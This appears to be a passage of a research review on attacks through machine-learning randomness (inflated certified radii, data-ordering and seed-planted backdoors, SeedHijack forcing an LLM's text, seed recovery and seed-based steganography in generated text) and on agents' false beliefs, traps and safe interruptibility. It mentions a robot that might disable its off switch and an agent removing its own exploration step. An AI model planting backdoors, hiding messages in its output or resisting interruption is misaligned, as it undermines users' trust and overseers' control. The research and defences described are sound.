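Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier misjudge it. Randomised smoothing is a way to certify that no such change exists within a certain distance of a given image. The software adds random noise to the image thousands of times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins easily, small changes can't overturn it. The certified distance, or radius, is

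R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In practice the software uses a cautious low estimate of p_A and sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, a p_A of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.06 and a p_A of 0.99 gives 0.58.

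The formula is valid only if the noise follows a bell curve centred on zero. For example, a classifier might look at a single number and change its answer if that number falls by 0.06. Untampered noise pushes the number past that point about 40% of the time, so p_A is about 0.6 and the certified radius is 0.06, which is correct. If an attacker makes all the noise positive, the number never falls, so all 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer. The cautious estimate of p_A then rises to 0.9993 and the radius to 0.8, about 13 times too large.

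Dahiya and colleagues did this to real image classifiers by tampering with NumPy's generator. NumPy turns a 64-bit random number into a noise value, and one of the bits decides the value's sign. The attack changed only that bit. Its strongest version made all the noise positive and inflated the radius by up to 81 times.

That is the most extreme case among 500 test images. No radius could exceed about 0.8 in these tests, so that image's honest radius must have been about 0.01 or less. A more typical result is that 28% of the images whose classification stayed the same got a radius at least 1.5 times too large. Earlier work on another set of images found a 17% chance that a harmful change exists within 1.5 times the honest radius, and a 53% chance within twice that radius. An attacker can also use bad noise to shrink the radius, which makes the user waste time on more tests or discard a correct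 answer.

Dahiya and colleagues say that a user who watched only the classifier's accuracy wouldn't notice the attack, but this is doubtful for its strongest version. When they swapped in an all-positive noise distribution directly, which has the same effect, the number of correct answers fell from 374 to 314 out of 500.

### Why the standard tests missed it

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a suite of 15 statistical tests for random number generators and recommends that at least 980 of every 1,000 sequences pass each test. Whether the suite catches the attack depends on sequence length. At a million bits, the strongest version failed the simplest test, which compares the number of ones and zeros, on all 1,000 sequences. The mildest version, which inflated the radius by up to 18 times, passed on only 299. A separate attack changed other bits to draw the noise closer to zero, and its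 mildest version, which inflated the radius by up to 6 times, passed on 309. For both of these mildest versions, the pass rate dropped noticeably only above 100,000 bits, while NIST's recommended minimum for this test is 100 bits.

The tampering is much easier to detect in a long sequence of bits than in a short one. The strongest version turns one bit in every 64 into a zero, and half of those bits would have been zeros anyway. In 100 bits, this lowers the number of ones by less than one on average, while chance alone typically shifts the count by about five. In a million bits, it lowers the number by about 7,800, while chance typically shifts it by about 500. Milder versions remove fewer ones, so detecting them takes more bits.

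Testing the finished noise detects tampering better than testing the raw bits. A standard test for bell curves needed only 5,000 values to detect every version of the attack that skewed the noise, but it missed the mildest version of the attack that drew the noise closer to zero. Dahiya and colleagues therefore recommend running several tests on whatever distribution the software uses. Such tests can't run all the time because the NIST suite alone takes hours.

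### Harmful order from harmless data

Training a model also depends on random numbers. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, divides the training examples into small batches. It adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the errors on one batch, then moves on to the next. A full pass through the data is called an epoch. The software normally shuffles the examples so that each batch is a fair sample of the whole.

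An attacker who controls the shuffling can ruin the training without altering a single example, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed. The order matters because each batch changes the weights before the model gets the next one. If η is the size of each step, the total change to the weights over an epoch is

−η · (sum of the batches' gradients at the starting weights) + η² · (a term that depends on the order) + smaller terms

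A gradient is the direction in which the errors grow fastest, so subtracting it reduces them. The first sum is the same in any order, and the attack makes the order-dependent term hinder learning.

The attacker must control a component that delivers data to the training program, such as the storage system. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, because they can train a smaller one on the same data and use its errors to choose a harmful order for the data. The table shows test accuracy on two image tasks and one news task, with ranges across four harmful orders.

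| Task | Normal shuffling | Whole batches reordered | Examples regrouped into new batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 91% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 76% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AG News (text) | 91% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

Regrouping harmed the image models more than the table shows, because their best results came in the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting the data. After that, they did little better than guessing. Reordering whole batches barely affected the news model. Brief interference could have a lasting effect. In one test, the attacker reordered the batches only in the tenth epoch, and accuracy was still about 3% lower at the hundredth.

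Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors without altering any data. They picked genuine images whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of images containing a trigger. With one trigger, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not. Ordinary poisoned images achieved over 99%. With another trigger, the best rates were 34% and 18%, where guessing would give 10%. The attacker chooses which examples the model trains on as well as their order, so checking that each example appears exactly once per epoch could expose this attack. The check would not catch an attacker who only reorders the examples.

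### Backdoors in a model's starting numbers

Tampered random numbers can plant a backdoor in a model even when the training data and its order are untouched. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It can then tell any customer how to alter an application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

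The proof covers two simple kinds of model that pass their inputs through random functions and learn from the results. The company's numbers contain a hidden pattern that makes the backdoor work. For one kind of model, distinguishing these numbers from honestly generated ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve those problems. If they are right, the bank could inspect the weights, the training data and the random numbers without finding the backdoor.

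This was a theoretical result, but Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built a small version with ordinary scientific software, described in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. The secret key reversed 87% of the model's answers, and 99.9% after an adjustment, while a false key reversed about half, as expected by chance. The backdoored model was as accurate as a clean one, and none of six statistical tests distinguished the two.

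This is only limited evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. The tests also found no difference between two clean models, so they raised no false alarms, but nothing showed that they could detect a real backdoor. Collins and colleagues also don't know whether the lattice problem is hard at the small sizes they used. They point out that someone who kept a record of the inputs might notice the backdoor in use, because its owner has to make the same change to every input.

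In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more basic objection to the 2022 backdoor. Its key gives the owner no advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find harmful inputs that are even more effective than the ones it provides. Their own backdoor does give its owner an advantage, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The owner can find two very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical, which could help someone get past a recognition system.

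One backdoor for deep networks changes only how the trainer generates the random numbers in the first layer. Even someone with unlimited computing power can't reliably tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. The proof requires a first layer that randomly compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Many working networks don't meet all these conditions.

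Backdoors planted through false labels are easier to uncover in principle. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. Obtaining those examples may be hard, though. The proof also assumes that the attacker's secret reaches the model only through the labels, so it doesn't cover secrets in the random numbers.

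A defender could instead try to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that this is possible when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other well-structured functions. It leaves open whether this works for broader kinds of real data. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) finds that defence can be possible in principle but require too much computation to carry out.

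### Choosing a language model's tokens

A language model draws a token by using a random number to pick a point on a line divided among the possible tokens, so anyone who controls the number controls the token. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, SeedHijack, which made GPT-2, a small model from 2019, write exactly the text the attacker wanted in 538 of 540 trials. It also succeeded in all 180 trials on each of four newer models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and further training in following instructions or reasoning.

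That training didn't help because it changes the tokens' probabilities, and the attack acts after the model has computed them. Temperature and truncation made no difference for the same reason. Both failures involved tokens with a probability below one in ten million, which is too small for the software's arithmetic to handle reliably. In the other attempts, You and colleagues targeted only tokens with a larger probability, so the high success rate mostly confirms that the sampling procedure works as designed.

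The attacker must already be inside the running program, with access to its memory and to each token's probability. A corrupted software library could provide this access, and You and colleagues cite the SolarWinds and XZ Utils attacks as precedents. But an attacker with this access could also replace the text before the user receives it. Tampering with the random numbers has the advantage of leaving the model's weights and probabilities unchanged, so checks on those don't detect the attack.

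You et al. go further and say that existing methods can't detect the attack, but the text can reveal it. If the attacker forces ten tokens in a row that each had a probability of 0.001, the sequence had a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which anyone with the model can calculate. A filter that reads the finished text would also work as usual.

The proposed defence is a device that produces random numbers from quantum fluctuations. The attack succeeded in all 100 trials with an ordinary generator and in none of the 100 with quantum numbers. The median time per token barely changed, but the slowest 5% of tokens took at least 21 milliseconds, compared with a typical 13.

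You and colleagues concede that a cryptographic generator wouldn't stop an attacker who can replace the function that supplies the numbers. The same objection applies to the quantum device, because in their tests the program read previously generated quantum numbers from disk, and an attacker inside the program could replace that step too. They argue that the device is harder to corrupt than a software library, which is true, but the numbers still have to pass through software to reach the model. Quantum numbers therefore stop an attacker who can only predict a generator's output, but stopping one who can replace the output requires keeping the attacker out of every step between the device and the model.

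You and colleagues also state that the Mersenne Twister, an old and easily predictable generator, is the default in PyTorch and several programs for running language models, including vLLM. Dahiya and colleagues name Philox as PyTorch's default. The accounts probably differ because PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors and Philox on graphics processors. The study of text seeds described below also names Philox as the generator for vLLM. The default makes little difference to SeedHijack, which overrides the generator's output, but it matters to someone trying to work out a seed.

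### Recovering seeds from images

Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits a written prompt. The seed determines the noise, and traces of the noise remain in the finished picture. An attacker with the same model can therefore generate the noise for every possible seed and find which seed's noise best matches those traces.

Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, found that this search is practical because PyTorch keeps only 32 bits of a seed when it generates noise on a CPU. Even if a user enters a 64-bit seed, only about 4.3 billion noise patterns are possible. The official code for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 allowed only 100,000 seeds. For that code, the researchers recovered the seed for all 1,000 test images, in about 85 seconds each.

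They then examined 895 images posted on CivitAI, a site for sharing AI-generated pictures. About 95% had seeds within the 32-bit range. From those whose noise came from an ordinary processor, the researchers picked 50 and recovered every seed, taking about 140 minutes per image on two server processors. The attacker has to know the model, its settings and how it generates noise. Editing an image afterwards may prevent recovery, which is one explanation they give for failing to identify 5% of seeds in an earlier test.

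The attack was meant to copy valuable prompts. Two images made from the same prompt with different seeds can look less alike than images made from the same seed with slightly different prompts, so guessing a prompt by comparing images works poorly without the seed. Using the seed, the researchers guessed prompts that produced images 8% to 11% closer to the originals than those from the best earlier method, by one measure of visual similarity.

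The researchers reported the weakness to the developers of the affected programs. Hugging Face, which maintains one of the programs, acknowledged the report but planned no immediate change. The developers of Easy Diffusion discussed the weakness with the researchers, and the other developers had not replied by publication.

### Recovering seeds from text

Generated text also reveals a seed, because each token shows roughly where the random number that selected it fell between 0 and 1. A token with a probability of 0.5 rules out about half of the wrong seeds, so 32 such tokens would narrow 4.3 billion possible seeds to about one. A token with a probability of 0.99 rules out only 1% of them, so the same narrowing would take about 2,200 tokens.

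Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Steganography Without Modification*, tested seed recovery on 750 texts from six open models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters. Knowing the prompt, they recovered the exact 32-bit seed for 84.5% of the texts, in an average of 34 seconds on one graphics processor. The rate was 97.3% for English news stories but only 56.7% for computer code. Code contains many brackets, keywords and indents that the model is almost certain to write, and these reveal little about the random numbers.

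Keeping the prompt secret did not always prevent recovery of the seed. The researchers estimated the token probabilities with an empty prompt and looked for the seed that matched the most tokens. This almost never worked with 100 tokens, but under the most favourable settings tested, the success rate reached 100% for most combinations of model and subject by 600 to 800 tokens. Lower temperatures made recovery much harder because they make each token more predictable. In a smaller search of a million seeds, the success rate was about 70% at a temperature of 1.1, between 42% and 46% at 0.7, and zero at 0.1.

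To recover the seed, the searcher needs the complete, unedited text, the same model, its sampling settings and the tokens' probabilities. The seed must be short enough to search for, and the program must use its random numbers in a known way. If the prompt is unknown, the program must also not use top-p truncation, which can cause it to skip a random number when one token is nearly certain. The study mainly aimed to show that people could hide messages in text by choosing the seed, so it assumes a cooperative sender. An outsider trying to recover a commercial chatbot's seed might not know the model's probabilities or settings.

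None of these tampering and recovery experiments targeted the exploration of a deployed agent, and no published attack of that kind seems to exist. A recovered seed explains past output. It would help an attacker predict an agent's next exploratory action only if the agent kept using the same generator and the attacker knew how the agent turns random numbers into actions and what else uses the generator in the meantime. The theory of seed length shows that a short seed can make an agent predictable, but not how easily anyone could exploit this in a working system.

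### Longer seeds and secure generators

Longer seeds make exhaustive search impractical if the software uses every bit of them. Mächtle and colleagues' fastest search of text tried all 32-bit seeds in 12 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, trying all 64-bit seeds would take about 1,600 years.

For image generation, Mächtle and colleagues recommend ChaCha20, a cryptographic generator, with 256-bit seeds. It takes about eight times as long to produce the noise, but noise accounts for at most 0.037% of the time needed to make an image, so the total rises by less than 0.3%. Users can still save a seed and reuse it. Depending on the mode, PyTorch's existing add-on for secure random numbers either doesn't let users set a seed or encrypts the output of a generator that still has only 32-bit seeds.

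Dahiya and colleagues are more pessimistic about how much computing time secure random numbers take. Many machine-learning programs draw huge quantities of random numbers, and some secure methods need thousands of processor instructions for each one. Both assessments can be right, since an image generator draws its noise once and then does a lot of other work, while a program that adds noise to data may spend much of its time drawing numbers. Dahiya and colleagues also warn that even with a secure generator, an attacker can still interfere with the step that turns its output into a bell curve or some other shape.

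### Trusted sources and logged seeds

Secure generators don't stop a dishonest trainer from using different numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies for customers who pay someone else to train a model: the customer supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them honestly, or several servers produce them jointly by a method that works if at least one server is honest. Proving that the whole training run was honest takes much more work than the training itself. These remedies are also better suited to a customer who only needs computing power than to one who relies on the trainer to design the algorithm.

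In some cases, a customer could check a model's random layer with little computation by choosing the seed and the generator. Training leaves this layer unchanged in the model that Collins and colleagues built and in those that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, so the customer could recreate it and compare it with the one in the finished model. If training had changed the layer, the customer would also have to repeat or verify the training.

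Goldwasser and colleagues also consider adding random noise to every input when the model is in use, as randomised smoothing does. This can disrupt a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes to the input can be. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare larger changes. The noise must also come from a generator that nobody has tampered with.

Shumailov and colleagues say that developers should be able to show where the randomness used to order their training batches came from. If the seed is logged, an auditor can rerun the shuffle on a separate machine and check that the order matches. The same method would expose SeedHijack, because a clean copy of the model run with the logged seed would produce different text. The auditor needs the same versions of the software and model, and small rounding differences between machines can sometimes change a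 token without any attack.

Whether a log can be trusted also depends on how the seed was chosen. An operator who wants an unlikely result can try many seeds until one produces it, then log that seed as if it were the first. Someone else should therefore choose the seed, or several parties should choose it together. The seed also has to stay secret while the system depends on it.

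## False beliefs about actions the agent never tries

An agent can keep a false belief about an action for ever even if nobody tampers with its rewards or random numbers. The greedy recommender that stopped showing article B after one unlucky result is a simple case. The general argument goes like this:

- An agent avoids an action that it believes to be bad.
- Only trying the action would produce evidence against that belief.
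- The agent therefore never gets the evidence, and a false belief can last for ever.

False rewards can create such a belief, but so can bad luck, a flawed starting assumption or the agent's own reasoning.

### When the argument holds

Agents don't always avoid actions that look bad. UCB returns to a neglected arm once that arm's uncertainty bonus is large enough, and even a greedy agent avoids an arm only while another looks better. Avoidance also preserves only pessimistic false beliefs, because an agent that overrates an action will take it and discover the error.

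An agent can often correct a false belief about an action without trying it. Suppose the click rates of two articles, A and B, are known to add up to 1. A recommender that shows only A and measures a click rate of 0.4 can calculate that B's rate is 0.6.

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when this kind of indirect evidence is enough. Their greedy agent has a finite list of possible reward patterns, one of which is true, and always acts on the pattern that best fits its data. Suppose A actually earns 0.5 and B earns 0.75, but the list also includes a pattern in which A earns 0.5 and B earns 0.2. An agent that believes the false pattern will always choose A, and A's results will fit the false pattern as well as the true one. They call such a false pattern a decoy.

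They proved that the greedy agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever data it starts with, if and only if the list contains no decoy. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one trial of each arm, it has some chance of getting stuck forever, though that chance can be very small.

Decoys are common enough that the greedy agent fails on almost all linear bandits, even though each arm's reward is evidence about the others. The agent can do better when it serves many different users. For example, an article that looks poor for most readers may look best for a few, and their clicks then provide the missing evidence. In linear problems, the greedy agent succeeds if its users vary enough.

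### The five-and-ten problem

In some cases from decision theory, the agent reasons its way into the bad belief. In the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses in detail, an agent that knows its own program and cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. In the version described in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, the agent spends some time looking for a proof that taking the five is better. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten.

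Such a proof may be possible because, in standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent takes the five and gets five dollars, then the statement "if I take the five, I get five dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true. The statement "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars" is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten.

The agent can now reason as follows:

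1. Suppose there is a proof of the statement. With enough time, the agent will find it and take the five.
2. The agent then gets five dollars, so the first half of the statement is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
3. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that anyone who can prove step 3 can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore finds this proof and takes the five.

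The agent's mistake is using this kind of "if" statement to choose an action. The proof contains no logical error, so thinking for longer doesn't help. *Embedded Agency* also considers an agent that accepts the shortest proof about each action. This agent takes the ten in the simple case, but misleading proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict.

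Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour often fails as well. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Its estimate of what happens if it goes right is then well defined, but useless for deciding where to go because it includes all the other effects of damaged circuits. The agent therefore keeps going left.

### A trader that never loses its bet

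Similar trouble arises for agents that learn from experience. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what other programs will do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The traders are simple programs, and the prices must not let any efficient trader make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Traders that predict badly usually lose money, and with it their influence on prices.

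An agent's false belief about an action can go uncorrected if the agent never takes that action. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, using beliefs set by a betting market. One trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten. The bet makes the ten look worthless, so the agent takes the five. The trader then gets its stake back, because the bet only applied if the agent took the ten, and it can make the same bet in the next round. If the trader has $1,000 and all the others together have $10, they can't move the price much. They can't win the trader's money either, because bets about the ten are never settled.

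This shows that some logical inductors lead an agent to take the five, but not that most do. In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether a single rich trader was representative. Another replied that the behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often consider the worst case. The first reader also suggested making the market give every action at least a small probability. That wouldn't be enough, because the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten.

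Decision markets, in which experts predict the results of several actions before someone chooses one, have the same weakness. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that nobody can check the predictions about the actions that weren't chosen, so an expert may gain by misleading the decision maker. One remedy is to give every action some chance of being chosen and to scale up the payoffs for predictions about unlikely actions, much as Exp3 divides a reward by the arm's probability.

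### Priors that threaten hell

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that starting beliefs can determine almost everything that AIXI, an idealised agent no computer could run, does. AIXI starts with a probability for every computable environment, and these starting probabilities are called its prior. It updates them as it observes the world, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

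Leike and Hutter choose any computable policy and build a "dogmatic" prior around it. Most of the prior's weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 for ever after any deviation, which they call hell. With ε as a small number chosen in advance, the relative weights are

- 1/(1 + ε) for the environment with hell
- ε/(1 + ε) for an ordinary mixture of all environments

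While the agent follows the policy, both make identical predictions, so nothing it sees can change these weights. If values run from 0 to 1, the agent can expect at most ε/(1 + ε) from deviating. With ε = 0.05, it is about 95% sure that deviating leads to hell and expects at most 0.048 from doing so. It will therefore stick to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.05 from following it.

The policy can be very poor. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. The agent will keep averaging 1/3 per bit, although guessing at random would average 1/2. In a bandit problem, it can get stuck on any arm with an average reward above zero. Its predictions about its own policy become accurate, but it learns nothing about the alternatives.

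However, a threat of endless punishment doesn't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward. An agent can also escape if it plans far enough ahead and knows that every state remains reachable from every other. Leike and Hutter consider dogmatic priors unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the result as a limitation of AIXI and suggests adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling.

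### Making the agent try the action

The standard remedy is an exploration step, which makes an agent sometimes take an action for a reason other than its expected value. If the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes each bill at random with a small probability, the rich trader's bet is sometimes settled and the trader loses money. *Two Major Obstacles* reports that such an agent learns to take the ten in nearly every round in which it doesn't randomly choose the five.

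The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, as *Embedded Agency* points out, it could treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Agents that rely on proofs have a similar device called the chicken rule, which makes the agent take any action it proves it won't take. This blocks the misleading proof about the ten, because an agent that found it would be able to prove that it won't take the ten.

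Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a rule for deciding what to test. Their agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and predicts its reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further below the total predicted.

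Suppose the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. The agent takes the five and expects 0.5, while one hypothesis is that it should take the ten and will receive 1. The agent has to test this hypothesis even if it is pessimistic about the ten. Each test yields exactly 1, as predicted, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting the hypothesis. But the theory covers only the immediate reward of each choice, so it doesn't account for actions that would ruin later rounds.

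### Traps

Sometimes an action does lead to a permanently bad state. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time. In the paper's example, action a gives a reward of 1 in every round, while action b leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent with no other information can't tell which environment it is in, so no algorithm can do well in both.

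Random exploration increases the risk that an agent takes a fatal action. Suppose an agent explores in 1% of rounds by picking one of ten actions at random, and one of those actions destroys it. The risk is one in a thousand per round, so the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Even if the agent explores less over time, so that the risk falls as 1/t, where t is the round number, it still eventually takes the fatal action with probability 1.

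Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a much more general version. They consider agents guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because any untried plan might lead to a higher reward. If the true environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it can no longer destroy itself.

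An agent in a trap can still meet this standard of performance, because the standard compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, and in a trap every policy may be equally bad. Ordinary regret has the same flaw when an adversary reacts to the learner's past actions.

### Exploring when the information is worth it

*Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 post, argues that an agent should try a new action only if it believes the action isn't a trap and expects the information to be worth more than the reward it might lose by trying. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per round and has 1,000 rounds left. It thinks an untried action has a 20% chance of paying 0.6 per round, which would add about 100 units in total. The expected benefit is about 20 units, and a harmless failure loses at most 0.5, so the agent should try the action. If it also believes there is a 5% chance that the action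 will end all future rewards, the expected loss rises by about 25 units, which exceeds the expected benefit, so it should not try the action.

That decision relies on the 5% estimate being accurate. AIXI weighs the value of information in this way, but a dogmatic prior still controls its behavior, because the agent uses the false belief to judge whether the belief is worth testing. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that explores more when it expects to learn more. A threat of hell doesn't deter Inq, but Inq doesn't avoid real traps either, and the theorem by Cohen and colleagues applies to it.

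*Musings on Exploration* is more optimistic about indirect evidence. An agent doesn't need to start a nuclear war to learn that one would be terrible, because small tests and models provide enough evidence. The post also argues that an imaginary trap usually requires an extra law of nature that applies to only one action, so an agent that prefers simple explanations should give the trap little weight.

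A commenter disagreed that most traps leave such clues. For example, experiments to test whether a high-energy process is safe might need energies high enough to cause the disaster. The commenter also described simple hypotheses that predict well up to a critical moment and then become misleading. Past observations can't rule out these hypotheses or the decoys that Slivkins and colleagues describe.

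### Asking an adviser

An agent can also get evidence about an action by watching someone else take it. In Kosoy's method, the agent can hand a decision to an adviser and observe the adviser's action and its result. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. Since the adviser avoids traps, the agent treats an action as safe if the adviser would sometimes take it under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. When the agent can't establish that an action is safe, it delegates.

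The adviser doesn't have to be very good, because the agent can learn which of the safe actions is best. With a discount factor of 0.9999, which makes roughly the next 10,000 rounds matter, Kosoy's bounds are about 1,000 for regret and about ten for the number of delegations, ignoring constants. Those constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, and the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

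Cohen and colleagues designed a similar agent, Mentee, which lets a mentor do its exploring. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. In a simple simulated environment where some mistakes were irreversible, it did better than both a weak mentor and earlier agents that explored for themselves.

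A mentor can't help much if every situation is new. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent must generally either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also earn rewards and never see the same state twice. The agent applies what it has learned to similar states and asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. Its average loss compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both shrink to zero. But if n numbers describe each state, the bound on the total loss over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Over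 a million steps, the bound is about 32,000 for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10, ignoring constants.

All these guarantees depend on the adviser. If Kosoy's adviser sometimes entered traps, the agent would wrongly learn that the actions leading there were safe.

### Learning from simpler agents

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggested that an agent could learn mostly from the trials of similar but simpler agents. A very large agent facing the five-and-ten problem could simulate a slightly smaller one, see what happens when the smaller agent takes the ten, and apply the result to itself. Some of the simpler agents might ruin themselves, but most agents wouldn't have to take that risk. The post's author replied that the usual design for logical inductors still requires each agent to explore infinitely often, so learning from others wouldn't make an agent explore less.

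*An environment for studying counterfactuals* raises another difficulty. An early stage of a logical inductor can decide whether to explore, and later stages can learn from the result. But a later stage may be able to infer that it isn't about to explore. It then knows it won't take certain actions, and again has no sound way to estimate what would happen if it did.

Readers of that post also disagreed about when exploration makes sense. One called it a hack in one-off decisions, where it only serves to make the agent's estimates well defined. That reader had no objection to it in repeated problems such as bandits, where early trials inform later rounds.

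### Would an agent remove its own exploration step?

*Musings on Exploration* predicts that a capable agent would rewrite its program to remove any exploration step. AIXI estimates that its preferred policy is better than the same policy with random trials added. Its estimates already include the value of anything it might learn, so it would count the forced trials as a loss.

A commenter wasn't convinced, arguing that an agent has a reason to keep exploration if it can recognise that exploration is useful. An agent that uses the chicken rule might see that without the rule it could no longer reason properly about actions it doesn't take. The rule may also do little harm, because the agent may never find a proof that triggers it.

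The two arguments concern different agents, and neither side offers a proof about agents in general. AIXI can estimate the value of an untried action without exploring, while some agents that reason about their own programs can't. The prediction is most worrying for an agent with a dogmatic prior, which needs forced trials to correct its belief but expects each one to lead to hell.

### Interruptions by a well-meaning operator

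People can also distort an agent's beliefs while trying to protect it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time. When it rains, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so the robot earns nothing. If each job takes one step, outdoor work now averages 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. If the operator later stopped interrupting, a robot that never went outside wouldn't find out. A robot might also learn to prevent interruptions, for example by disabling the off switch.

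Orseau and Armstrong propose that an interruption temporarily replace the agent's action, so that the agent seems to have chosen to stop. Whether this solves the problem depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning bases its estimates on the best action available next, while Sarsa, another standard method, uses the action the agent actually takes next. So if the operator forces a poor action, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the action before it, but Q-learning doesn't.

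In one of their examples, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or move to a second state and back, earning 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. Suppose the operator interrupts the agent in the second state at least half the time and forces an action that pays 0. Even if all later steps pay 1, moving is now worth at most

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75

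Sarsa takes the interruptions into account and learns to stay. Q-learning still values moving at 2, because its update uses the value of the best next action whether or not the agent will be free to take it. A small change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

The proof for both methods requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so the operator can't always interrupt it at the same point. The chance of interruption may approach 1, but only slowly. With its constants set to 1, one schedule in the paper guarantees that each of two actions has at least a 1/(2n) chance of being tried on the nth visit to a state. Over a million visits, that guarantees only about seven trials of each action on average, so a false belief could take a very long time to correct.

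The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover environments with traps. Orseau and Armstrong have a separate result for an idealised agent in all deterministic computable environments. They leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safe to interrupt. They add that planned interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown, may need a different solution, because the agent should prepare for them instead of ignoring them.

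## Environments that react to exploration

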